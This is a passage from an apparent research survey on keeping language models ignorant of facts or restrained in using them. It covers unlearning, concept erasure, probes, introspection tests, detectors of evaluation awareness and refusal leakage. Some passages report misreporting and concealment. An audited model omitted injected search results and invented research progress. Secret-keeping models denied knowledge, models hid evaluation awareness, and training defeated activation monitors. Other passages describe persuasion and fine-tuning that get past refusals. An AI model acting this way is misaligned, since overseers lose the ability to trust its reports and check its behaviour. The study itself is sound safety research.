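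One explanation is that training a finished model usually changes its behaviour only superficially and leaves its old abilities intact. The model then withholds the knowledge, in the sense used earlier, although the developer meant to remove it from the weights. Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training a new network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The copy performed about as well as a model trained only on harmless text, presumably because it could not learn knowledge that never affected those outputs. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work covered only models of up to 500 million weights and up to 500 steps of retraining.

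### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering fails if the labels are wrong, and unlearning fails because knowledge is spread through the network. Shilov and colleagues address both problems by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted knowledge during training, so that they can delete it afterwards. For biology, the method works as follows:

1. Reserve a few units in every layer. In the Wikipedia model, these were one of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part of the layer that processes each position separately.
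2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, update only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on text labelled as something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When it trains on text without a confident label, update all the weights as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled biology text could change weights throughout the network, but most of what the model learned from it went into the reserved weights. Once these had begun to handle biology, new examples mostly changed those same weights.

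The researchers measured how much escaped by training a model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

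A filter that missed the same text would have leaked all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. It also removed more than a strict filter that dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, while preserving more knowledge of those subjects. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as with the strict filter. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

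These models had at most 254 million weights, and the researchers judged them only by how well they predicted text. Current models are thousands of times larger, so the results show that the idea can work in small models but not that it would work in current ones. If it did, one training run could produce both a full model for trusted users and a version without the dangerous knowledge for everyone else.

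### Erasing a fact from the activations

Filtering, unlearning and removable weights cannot remove what a model infers about a particular user, because the inference exists only in the activations, but researchers can try to erase it there. *Amnesic Probing* deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could find the property. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a single-step method that provably prevents any linear probe from finding it.

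The guarantee rests on averages. A linear probe gives the activations *h* a score *w*·*h* + *b*, so its average score for women is the score of women's average activations. If women and men have the same average activations, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Let *z* be the user's sex, μ_z the average activations for that sex and μ the overall average. For any loss *L* that is convex in the score, including the usual logarithmic loss,

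$$\mathbb E\big[L(w\cdot h+b,\,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_z\big[L(w\cdot\mu_z+b,\,z)\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[L(w\cdot\mu+b,\,z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score. The equality holds because μ_z is the same for both groups. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same score, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. The usable information for linear readers is therefore zero.

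LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$h'=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ after rescaling, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a concept by steering is a special case of this formula, in which the activations already vary equally in every direction and average zero. Researchers can apply LEACE at every layer to stop later layers from restoring the fact.

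The guarantee does not cover readers that combine numbers in other ways. In the earlier hemisphere example, users in the south have the codes (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for month and weather, and users in the north have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer that multiplies the two numbers can still identify the hemisphere every time. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may be enough in practice because networks seem to carry many features along linear directions, but this is an observation about networks that the proof neither depends on nor supports.

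Even for linear readers, the guarantee concerns average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank people by group when the averages are equal. For example, a score could be 0 for every woman, 1 for nine men in ten and −9 for the tenth. Both groups average 0, but a random man outscores a random woman 90% of the time. Labeling everyone who scores above 0.5 a man and everyone else a woman would be correct for 95% of a group with equal numbers of each.

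Some newer methods try to make the activations fully independent of the fact, so that no reader could do better than guessing. This would erase much more than the fact. For example, activations that show a user plays netball also carry information about the user's sex, so full independence would require erasing part of what the user wrote.

Imperfect erasure can still be useful. In the hiring experiments described earlier, neutralising the directions for race and sex removed most of the difference in interview rates. This change in behaviour does not show that the models had become ignorant of race and sex.

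### Removing the clues from the prompt

A developer can also edit the prompt before the model sees it. This works well when one clue gives the fact away, such as a name on a job application. It works less well when many weak clues point the same way. Ten independent clues that each multiply the odds by 1.5 turn even odds into a probability of 98%, as in the earlier calculation. Deleting five of them still leaves odds of

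$$1.5^{5}\approx 7.6$$

or a probability of 88%.

The earlier experiments on personal attributes show the same problem in real text, since models could still infer many users' locations and genders after researchers removed the most obvious clues. Removing every clue can also make the task impossible. If the netball player's question left out netball, tiredness and everything else that correlates with sex, a doctor would have nothing to answer.

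Editing is more practical for tests, because the developer writes the prompt and can choose realistic details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. But editing removes only the clues that someone has noticed.

### Facts that models piece together

Filtering removes statements of a fact, but other documents may still contain enough evidence to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* tested this. The researchers chose five cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, and replaced each name with a random number. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. The known places were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement would identify the city. The researchers also added noise to the distances.

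When asked which city a number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing any reasoning and with no distances in the prompt. They could also use the answer to choose a common food in the unknown city, giving the right food a probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries.

The models seem to have made the inference during training. An untrained copy essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements into its prompt. This fits the argument from prediction, since a network that stores "Paris" can predict thousands of distances from one fact.

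In another task, the training data contained only the results of coin flips. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time still assigned a higher probability to the figure 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small set of documents contained the answer.

The ability was unreliable. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could define most simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When the data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. The researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would require much more complex inferences.

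The training data also made the task easier than it would be for a filtered model. It contained thousands of clean statements about each city under a consistent name, whereas a filter would leave hints scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both models attempted, and both are now far behind the best models. The failures are therefore weak evidence about what current models can infer.

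Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a sharper limit in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained four models on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact and usually combined them correctly when they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance without written reasoning.

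The network failed even though its training data included 450 other invented couples, along with the combined answer for each. The researchers tried training the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, so the network could look them up in order. They also tried rewarding the network for representing the spouse partway through. Neither change helped. They suspect that training teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an answer, in a representation it cannot use to look up another fact.

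The models did better under other conditions. They could combine two facts without writing anything first if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also did this about 20% of the time when they had learned one fact in the experiment and the other in their original training. For example, a model that had learned which programming language an invented person likes could sometimes say who created that language.

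The two studies agree better than they appear to. In the distance task, identifying Paris helped the model fit the statements it was training on, whereas training did not reward the model for storing where Russ's spouse was born. The food question did require combining two facts, but the link between Paris and French food came from the model's original training. Balesni and colleagues also found some success under that condition.

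This suggests that after a developer removes a dangerous fact, a model that answers immediately may not combine the separately learned facts that imply it. But most strong models now reason in writing, and written reasoning let the tested models combine the facts. The inference would then at least appear in text that a monitor can read.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Suppose that a developer has removed a fact so thoroughly that the model cannot infer it from anything it knows. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that a user can put it back. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after removal and *q* is a question about the removed subject, a suitable explanation *p* in the prompt can give

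$$\hat M(p+q)\approx M(q)$$

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer removes the idea of a tiger perfectly, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra. A user can then define an animal as a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask about it. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" too, but the model would then get worse at recognising zebras.

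The argument applies even to a model that never saw the removed knowledge, so better unlearning does not refute it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They report no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested models on 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, supplying the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, although they lacked the knowledge without the abstracts. Circuit breaking kept models from using the abstracts, but every defence failed when the researchers supplied the abstracts and also trained the models further.

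How much this matters depends on who supplies the information. A user who already has a dangerous recipe may gain little when a model repeats it, though the model could still help them understand or apply it. A developer could even benefit by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only for trusted users.

Neither consideration helps with hidden facts about the user or the situation. The netball player gives clues to her sex because she wants help, and a test contains clues that it is a test because a developer wrote it. Keeping a model ignorant of such facts means weakening the general knowledge that connects the clues to them, just as preventing all reasoning about tigers means weakening what the model knows about zebras.

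### Avoiding models of people altogether

A much broader proposal would remove that general knowledge for a whole subject. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for more work on advanced AI systems that do not model people. They said researchers were neglecting this approach but did not claim it was clearly better.

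Their main argument concerns checking a system's work. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and reviewers find the design convincing. If the system has no model of people, it cannot have tailored the design to the reviewers' judgement, so their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it can predict what reviewers will approve of, it may have produced a design that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies old tests, which makes the test score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

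They also worry that a system built with mistakes could use its understanding of people to manipulate them or hide what it is doing. A faulty system that understood only puzzles would lack the knowledge to do this. The concern resembles the one about evaluation awareness, since a model that knew nothing about developers and their habits would have trouble working out that they were testing it.

Kumar and Garrabrant list four costs:

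- **Usefulness.** Much of what people want from AI depends on what people want. A system that can prove theorems but knows nothing about human values does not obviously lead to a good future.
- **Hidden clues.** Tasks carry traces of the people who set them. A transit problem involves passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.
- **Instructions.** People usually leave important conditions out when they describe a task. A system without a model of people cannot fill in what they meant.
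- **Performance.** Some valuable abilities may require imitating parts of human thinking, which could bring information about human preferences along with them.

Human oversight adds another difficulty because when people examine and correct a system's reasoning, the system learns from the corrections what those people look for.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all. They expected a system trained on human text to develop models of people much more readily than one trained in an artificial virtual world. Today's leading AI systems are first trained to predict an enormous amount of human text, and inferring who wrote a text helps them predict it.

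## How to check that a model is ignorant

If a developer has tried to remove a fact from a model, or to stop the model from inferring it, a single successful probe can show that the attempt failed. For example, if a probe predicts users' sex much better from the model's activations than the same kind of probe does from the raw prompts, the model is not ignorant of users' sex, at least by the weaker definition of representation. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the model is ignorant, because a different probe or different prompts might give a different result.

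The definition of usable information makes this asymmetry exact. It refers to the best rule in the reader's set 𝒱, which no particular rule *f* in the set can beat, so

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\;\ge\;H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

A probe that lowers the loss by 0.4 bits on new prompts is evidence of at least 0.4 bits of usable information. But a probe can fail to lower the loss even when usable information is present.

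A claim of ignorance also has to cover much more than any test can:

- **All relevant contexts.** The model must not represent the fact in any conversation it is likely to have, including long ones, ones in other languages and ones where a user supplies clues on purpose.
- **Stronger readers.** A linear probe can miss a fact that a nonlinear probe would find, or that a later layer of the network can use.
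- **Later changes.** A model that is ignorant today may learn the fact from further training or read it in a document that someone adds to the prompt.

Testing more conversations helps with the first of these, but only up to a point. If a reader would find the fact in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it finds nothing in *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 conversations without a finding, the developer can be fairly confident that the reader would find the fact in less than 1% of conversations. But if the reader detects the fact in only one in ten of the conversations where the model represents it, the model could still be representing it in 10% of all conversations.

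### Questions and tasks

The easiest check is to ask for the fact. A correct answer to a question that is hard to guess shows that the model has the fact, but a model that has the fact can still answer wrongly because it fails to express it or withholds it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes earlier research in which changing the format of a question was enough to recover supposedly unlearned information. Models treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations for dangerous text, resisted many automated attacks but not prompts people wrote by hand.

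Developers can also set tasks that require the fact without asking for it. A model that won't name City 50337 might still choose French food for someone who lives there. For a fact about a user, developers can compare replies to matched prompts, such as whether the recommended amount of iron changes when netball is replaced with rugby. A difference would need further investigation, since it could come from the sport itself.

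### Probes on the activations

A probe can still find traces of what a model was supposed to forget, even when the model's answers reveal none of it. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested this on models that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. They trained linear probes to tell whether a text belonged to the unlearned set, and estimated how many bits of that information could be read from both the original model and the unlearned one. They call this quantity residual knowledge.

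In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, left 0.41 bits of information. RMU left 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the unwanted texts had 0.002. SimNPO, another unlearning method, left 0.14 bits. It scored about the same as RMU on a standard test of outputs (0.73 against 0.72), so the difference that the probes found between the two methods did not show up in the output test.

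These probes detect whether a text was in the unlearned set, not whether the model knows what the text says about an author. The estimates also look rough. Residual and removed knowledge should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the original model is the same, but for Llama the total ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Goel and colleagues point out that their method gives a lower bound, so a high score is enough to show that knowledge remains, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

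Probes also miss stored facts that aren't active. According to Deeb and Roger, probes do badly on RMU models even though the right prompt can still extract the knowledge.

### Retraining on related facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

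$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

In other words, if the true answer had been different, the final weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that can reveal when it is false:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Have the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
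4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining data doesn't include the last 157 facts. If the model can answer questions about them afterward, the answers must already have been in its weights. The idea is that unlearning often hides many facts in the same way, so training the model to give some of them again can undo the hiding for the rest.

They tested three unlearning methods this way, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For each method, they calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts from the model's original training was at least 88% for every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on general questions to 25%, the model still recovered most of the dates it was supposed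 to have lost.

The results were different for random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model themselves. Two of the methods had recovery rates under 35%, which is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining. The researchers suspect that brief additional training makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

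RMU had a high recovery rate even on the birthdays. Yet in Goel and colleagues' study, which also used invented facts, probes detected the least residual knowledge after RMU. The two studies used different data, but together they suggest that a method can do well against probes because it disrupts the activations while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a case where they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half still contained everything it had learned, but accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

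A model could still pass this test without being ignorant. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another, which rules out skills such as programming. It detects stored answers, so it can't show whether a model would infer a particular user's sex from a new prompt.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

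The 31% score for birthdays shows how a model scores on that test when it doesn't know the answers. Without such a comparison, even a score at chance can mislead. Gulati and Wunder (2026) demonstrated this in *Deletion You Can Check* with two small models that they trained further on 1,000 texts. They also repeated the training without 200 of those texts, so that they had models known not to have learned from those 200 at that stage.

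A common test of forgetting compares how well a model predicts deleted texts with how well it predicts texts it never trained on. The deletion passes if the scores don't separate the two groups, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. On a set of book excerpts, the retrained models had AUROCs of 0.12 and 0.26, so they would have failed the test even though their additional training did not include the deleted texts.

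The comparison texts came from a different set of books, so the test was partly detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison texts from the same source as the deleted ones, one model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this correction for only one of the two models, and did so after seeing the original result.

The test can also wrongly pass a badly damaged model. On a set of scientific abstracts where the retrained models did score near 0.5, four settings of one unlearning method passed on average. But under these settings, the typical probability the model gave to each token of the texts it was meant to keep fell to less than a twelfth of its earlier value. None of the three unlearning methods tried on the abstracts passed once the researchers also required the change to be specific to the deleted texts and the model to remain useful.

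Gulati and Wunder recommend running any test on a retrained model before using the test to judge an unlearned one. Retraining is practical for 200 texts and a model with about a billion weights. For a fact spread across the original training data of a leading model, it would require retraining that model from scratch.

### Asking the model what it knows

Asking the model whether it knows or has inferred something would take much less work, but its answer may be wrong. The secret-keeping models denied facts that affected their answers. Researchers also disagree about whether even a model with no reason to deny anything can report what is in its activations.

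In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could notice known concepts added to their activations. In one case, he recorded the activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

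Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that Lindsey's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent other details about their experience.

Lindsey counts a model's report on its internal state as introspective if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than from the state directly causing the model to say a word. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

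Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, an injection and an unusual state always occurred together. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the prompt's effects.

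In some studies, models predicted labels computed from their own activations. A re-examination of these studies found that a simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have needed any access to their internal states.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses the two cases may have access to its state but be wrong about the cause. It claims only that, under some prompts, a model's responses carry information about whether someone injected a concept and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link, since interventions on particular components changed whether a model reported an injection and where in the text it placed the injection. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models that detect an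 injection often make up what the concept was.

For checking ignorance, it matters less whether this deserves to be called introspection than how often the reports are right. Suppose there is an even chance that a model represents a fact, that it says so 20% of the time when it does, and that it never says so otherwise. If the model says no, the probability that it represents the fact is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx 44\%$$

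The denial lowers the probability by only six points, even at the highest detection rate Lindsey found. An admission can be more informative, particularly if it includes a correct detail that the question didn't suggest. But the question itself may have prompted the inference.

### Testing the detectors against known labels

To measure how often a detector misses an inference, researchers need cases where they know the model made it. They usually lack such cases for evaluation awareness, because a model may not infer that a benchmark prompt is a test. Donnelly and colleagues built their model organism to provide them.

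The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. These describe a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The trained model added the sign to its own answers, but it also wrote at length about whether it was in a test. Further training on edited replies removed most of that reasoning and kept the sign. The researchers could then label a prompt by whether the model's answer to it contained the sign.

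They ran the organism on 16 sets of prompts, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) saying it was an X100 model. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 15% of answers to real users' messages. It appeared in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in 94% when the system prompt also mentioned an evaluation. When the system prompt said there was no evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every set.

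The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, at 11 positions from the user's message to the early part of the answer. They used three kinds of tool:

- **Ten linear probes.** Four came from pairs of prompts that described either a test or ordinary use. The other six came from passages in which the original model had written about being tested.
- **Twenty-two Jacobian lens readouts.** These measured how strongly the lens showed words such as "benchmark" or "exam", in some cases subtracting the score for unrelated words or for words such as "customer".
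- **Activation oracles.** The researchers asked these trained readers whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and compared the scores for the two answers.

All the tools were built on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool at the most informative position, just before the model starts to reason.

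| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with added signs of a test | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, requests with placeholders that hint at a test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool worked on all four sets, though some of the scores look useful. On Triggers, none clearly beat guessing. A developer with a new kind of prompt could not know which row applied. The scores are also generous, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results. As a control, they scored 12 unrelated directions in the same way. The top score among these had a median of 0.69, higher than the best probe.

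The high scores on BBH are suspect for another reason. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool could do well by picking up the wording of the task. The activation oracle's special training added little. With that training switched off and the same freedom to choose the best version, the score fell only from 0.63 to 0.58.

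Donnelly and colleagues list several limits of their label. The sign follows one kind of awareness much better than another. It tends to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected that the user meant to test it (−0.09). The sign was rare on tasks where the model uses tools, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, probably because these tasks looked so different from the training examples. The sign also expresses the awareness, so the awareness is not completely hidden. Finally, there is only one organism, made from one model with one recipe.

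The experiment shows that a negative reading from tools built on the original model is weak evidence of ignorance, even when the clues are as obvious as an exam question. It doesn't show that the activations lacked the information, because failing to find a representation doesn't rule it out. The additional training may have moved the representation to where these tools don't detect it, or the model may recognise some tests only while it is writing.

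### Monitoring every conversation

Since no test covers all contexts, a developer might run a detector on every conversation and raise an alarm whenever it finds the unwanted inference. Suppose that the model makes the inference in 1% of conversations, and that the alarm goes off in 80% of those and in 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.8}{0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.05}\approx 14\%$$

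In 100,000 conversations, the model makes the inference 1,000 times. The alarm catches 800 of these, but it also goes off in 4,950 conversations where the model didn't make the inference. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when deletions are rare. Gulati and Wunder tested detectors that compare a model before and after a deletion to work out which texts it lost. The best two had an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers project that if one text were deleted for every 100 the model kept, only 37% to 79% of the flagged texts would actually have been deleted.

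The total number of alarms is hard to interpret too. In the example, the alarm goes off in 5.75% of conversations, while an ignorant model would set it off in 5%. To tell these two rates apart, the developer would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which takes many conversations in which the model is known not to have made the inference. Researchers lack conversations labeled this way for evaluation awareness. Training can also produce models that defeat activation monitors.

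### Access and repetition

The checks need very different levels of access, and none of them gives a permanent result.

| Check | What it needs | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | The ability to send prompts | After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Probes and other readers | The activations and, for probes, labelled examples | After any further training, and for new kinds of prompts |
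| Retraining on related facts | The weights, computing power and a set of independent facts | After any further training that could add the knowledge |
| Comparison with a retrained model | The training data and procedure, and the cost of repeating the training | After any further training |
| Asking the model | The ability to send prompts | For every new version |
| Continuous monitoring | The activations from every conversation | All the time, with a new estimate of false alarms when the model or its users change |

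Even routine updates can affect these results. When Gulati and Wunder trained their models on 200 new texts without deleting anything, the models became worse at predicting the texts marked for deletion. This effect was 13% as large as that of real deletion for the scientific abstracts and 6% as large for the books. A developer who compared only the versions before and after such an update could mistake ordinary drift for partial forgetting.

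Most people outside the company that made a model can only send it prompts. They can ask for a fact, set tasks that require it and ask the model what it knows, but a model that has learned to withhold the fact may appear ignorant on all three tests.

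## Restraint as a safety goal

Under the goal of restraint, a model may infer a fact as long as it limits how it uses the fact and what it says about it. A model that only withholds a fact can therefore meet this goal, although it fails if the developer wanted the fact removed from the model. There are several kinds of restraint, and a model can achieve one while failing at another.

### Three forms of restraint

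- **Not stating the fact.** The model never asserts it in words.
- **Not disclosing the fact.** An observer cannot learn the fact from the outputs, whether from a statement or from a leak.
- **Not acting on the fact.** The output would be the same if the model had represented a different value, which is the strict standard adapted earlier from noninterference.

Suppose that the tired netball player asks how much iron she needs each day. The table compares four possible replies.

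| Reply | States her sex? | Discloses it? | Acts on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a woman, you need 18 mg" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You need 18 mg", from a model that tells men 8 mg | No | Yes, to someone who knows what it tells men | Yes |
| A question about periods that follows directly from the word "netball" | No | Yes, in part | No |
| The doses for both women and men, sent to every user | No | No | No |

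A developer who searched replies only for statements about sex would approve the recommendation of 18 mg, which doesn't mention the user's sex but depends on it and reveals it. The user may not mind, since she knows her own sex, but she may object if an employer can infer it from the company's chatbot logs. A rule against disclosure therefore has to specify who must not learn the fact.

Forbidding a model to act on the fact can rule out useful help. Listing both doses avoids the problem here because there are only two. If the right dose also depended on age, pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines, the model could not usefully list every combination, and ignoring these factors could be dangerous.

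*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, before asking for anything. While the model was still reading that the user's pain had gone, the Jacobian lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" instead. The danger is a hidden fact because the user never stated it, but it should still affect the model's reply.

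Evaluation awareness differs in that developers don't want the model to act on its inference but would rather it disclosed it. If a model recognises a test, they want it to behave as it would in real use, and if it also says that it recognises the test, they can treat the result with caution. Training a model never to mention tests would meet the weakest form of restraint but make the test results harder to interpret.

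### Why restraint often needs the inference

A chatbot that must keep quiet about pregnancies but discuss everything else has to be able to detect when a conversation involves one. Without that ability, it could hint at a pregnancy and have no way to detect that it had done so. A safety goal of keeping the model ignorant would therefore remove the inference that selective restraint depends on.

In one safety test, an auditing model gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "injection" as Opus 4.5 processed the results, which suggests that it had recognised a prompt injection, meaning text planted in the input to manipulate a model. Its reply left out the claims and reported invented research progress instead. The omission was noticeable, and the auditor followed up by checking whether Opus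 4.5 had seen the results. Inventing progress was also dishonest in a way that declining to discuss the results would not have been.

Whether a request is harmful is also a hidden fact, since few users state it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied how three small open models represent harmfulness and the decision to refuse. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow every request.

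At the end of the request, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. They scored a new request by how much closer its activations were to the harmful average μ^harmful than to the harmless one, over all *L* layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

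Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A similar score, computed at the end of the prompt, measured how close the activations were to those for refused requests.

The models' mistakes were the most informative cases, because in them a request's harmfulness did not match whether the model refused it. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that a model had wrongly answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it had wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them.

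These groupings could reflect differences in topic or style between the sets of requests, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the models' activations. They asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For harmless requests, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made the models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions carry different information.

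A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing that they are harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for these requests hardly changed. The example replies came from the same models with their refusal direction reversed, so the training may have taught them little except to stop refusing. A broader attack might also change how the models recognize harm.

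A model that answers a harmful request may still recognize it as harmful, and a developer can use that recognition to block the request. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the harmfulness score and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. The score caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on requests that used ready-made deceptive templates, catching 91.4% compared with 53.5% for the score. In some cases, persuasion also seemed to make the model represent a harmful request as harmless.

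### How a refusal gives a fact away

A model that refuses only when a sensitive fact is present can disclose the fact by refusing. Suppose that 20% of the people who ask about a certain medicine have a condition that they want to keep private. A chatbot infers the condition from their messages and refuses to discuss the medicine with 90% of the people who have it and 10% of those who don't. Someone who sees only a refusal can work out that the probability of the condition is

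$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 69\%$$

A vague refusal message doesn't prevent the leak, because the leak comes from how often each group receives the message. If the chatbot refuses two such questions and the refusals are independent, the probability that the user has the condition rises to about 95%. Answers also leak information, since a user who gets one has only a 3% chance of having the condition.

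To reduce the leak without answering more of the people who have the condition, the developer has to refuse more of the people who don't. In the table, the refusal rate is fixed at 90% for people with the condition and varies for everyone else.

| Refusal rate without the condition | Chance of the condition after a refusal | Chance of the condition after an answer | People without the condition refused, per 100 users |
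|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% | 8 |
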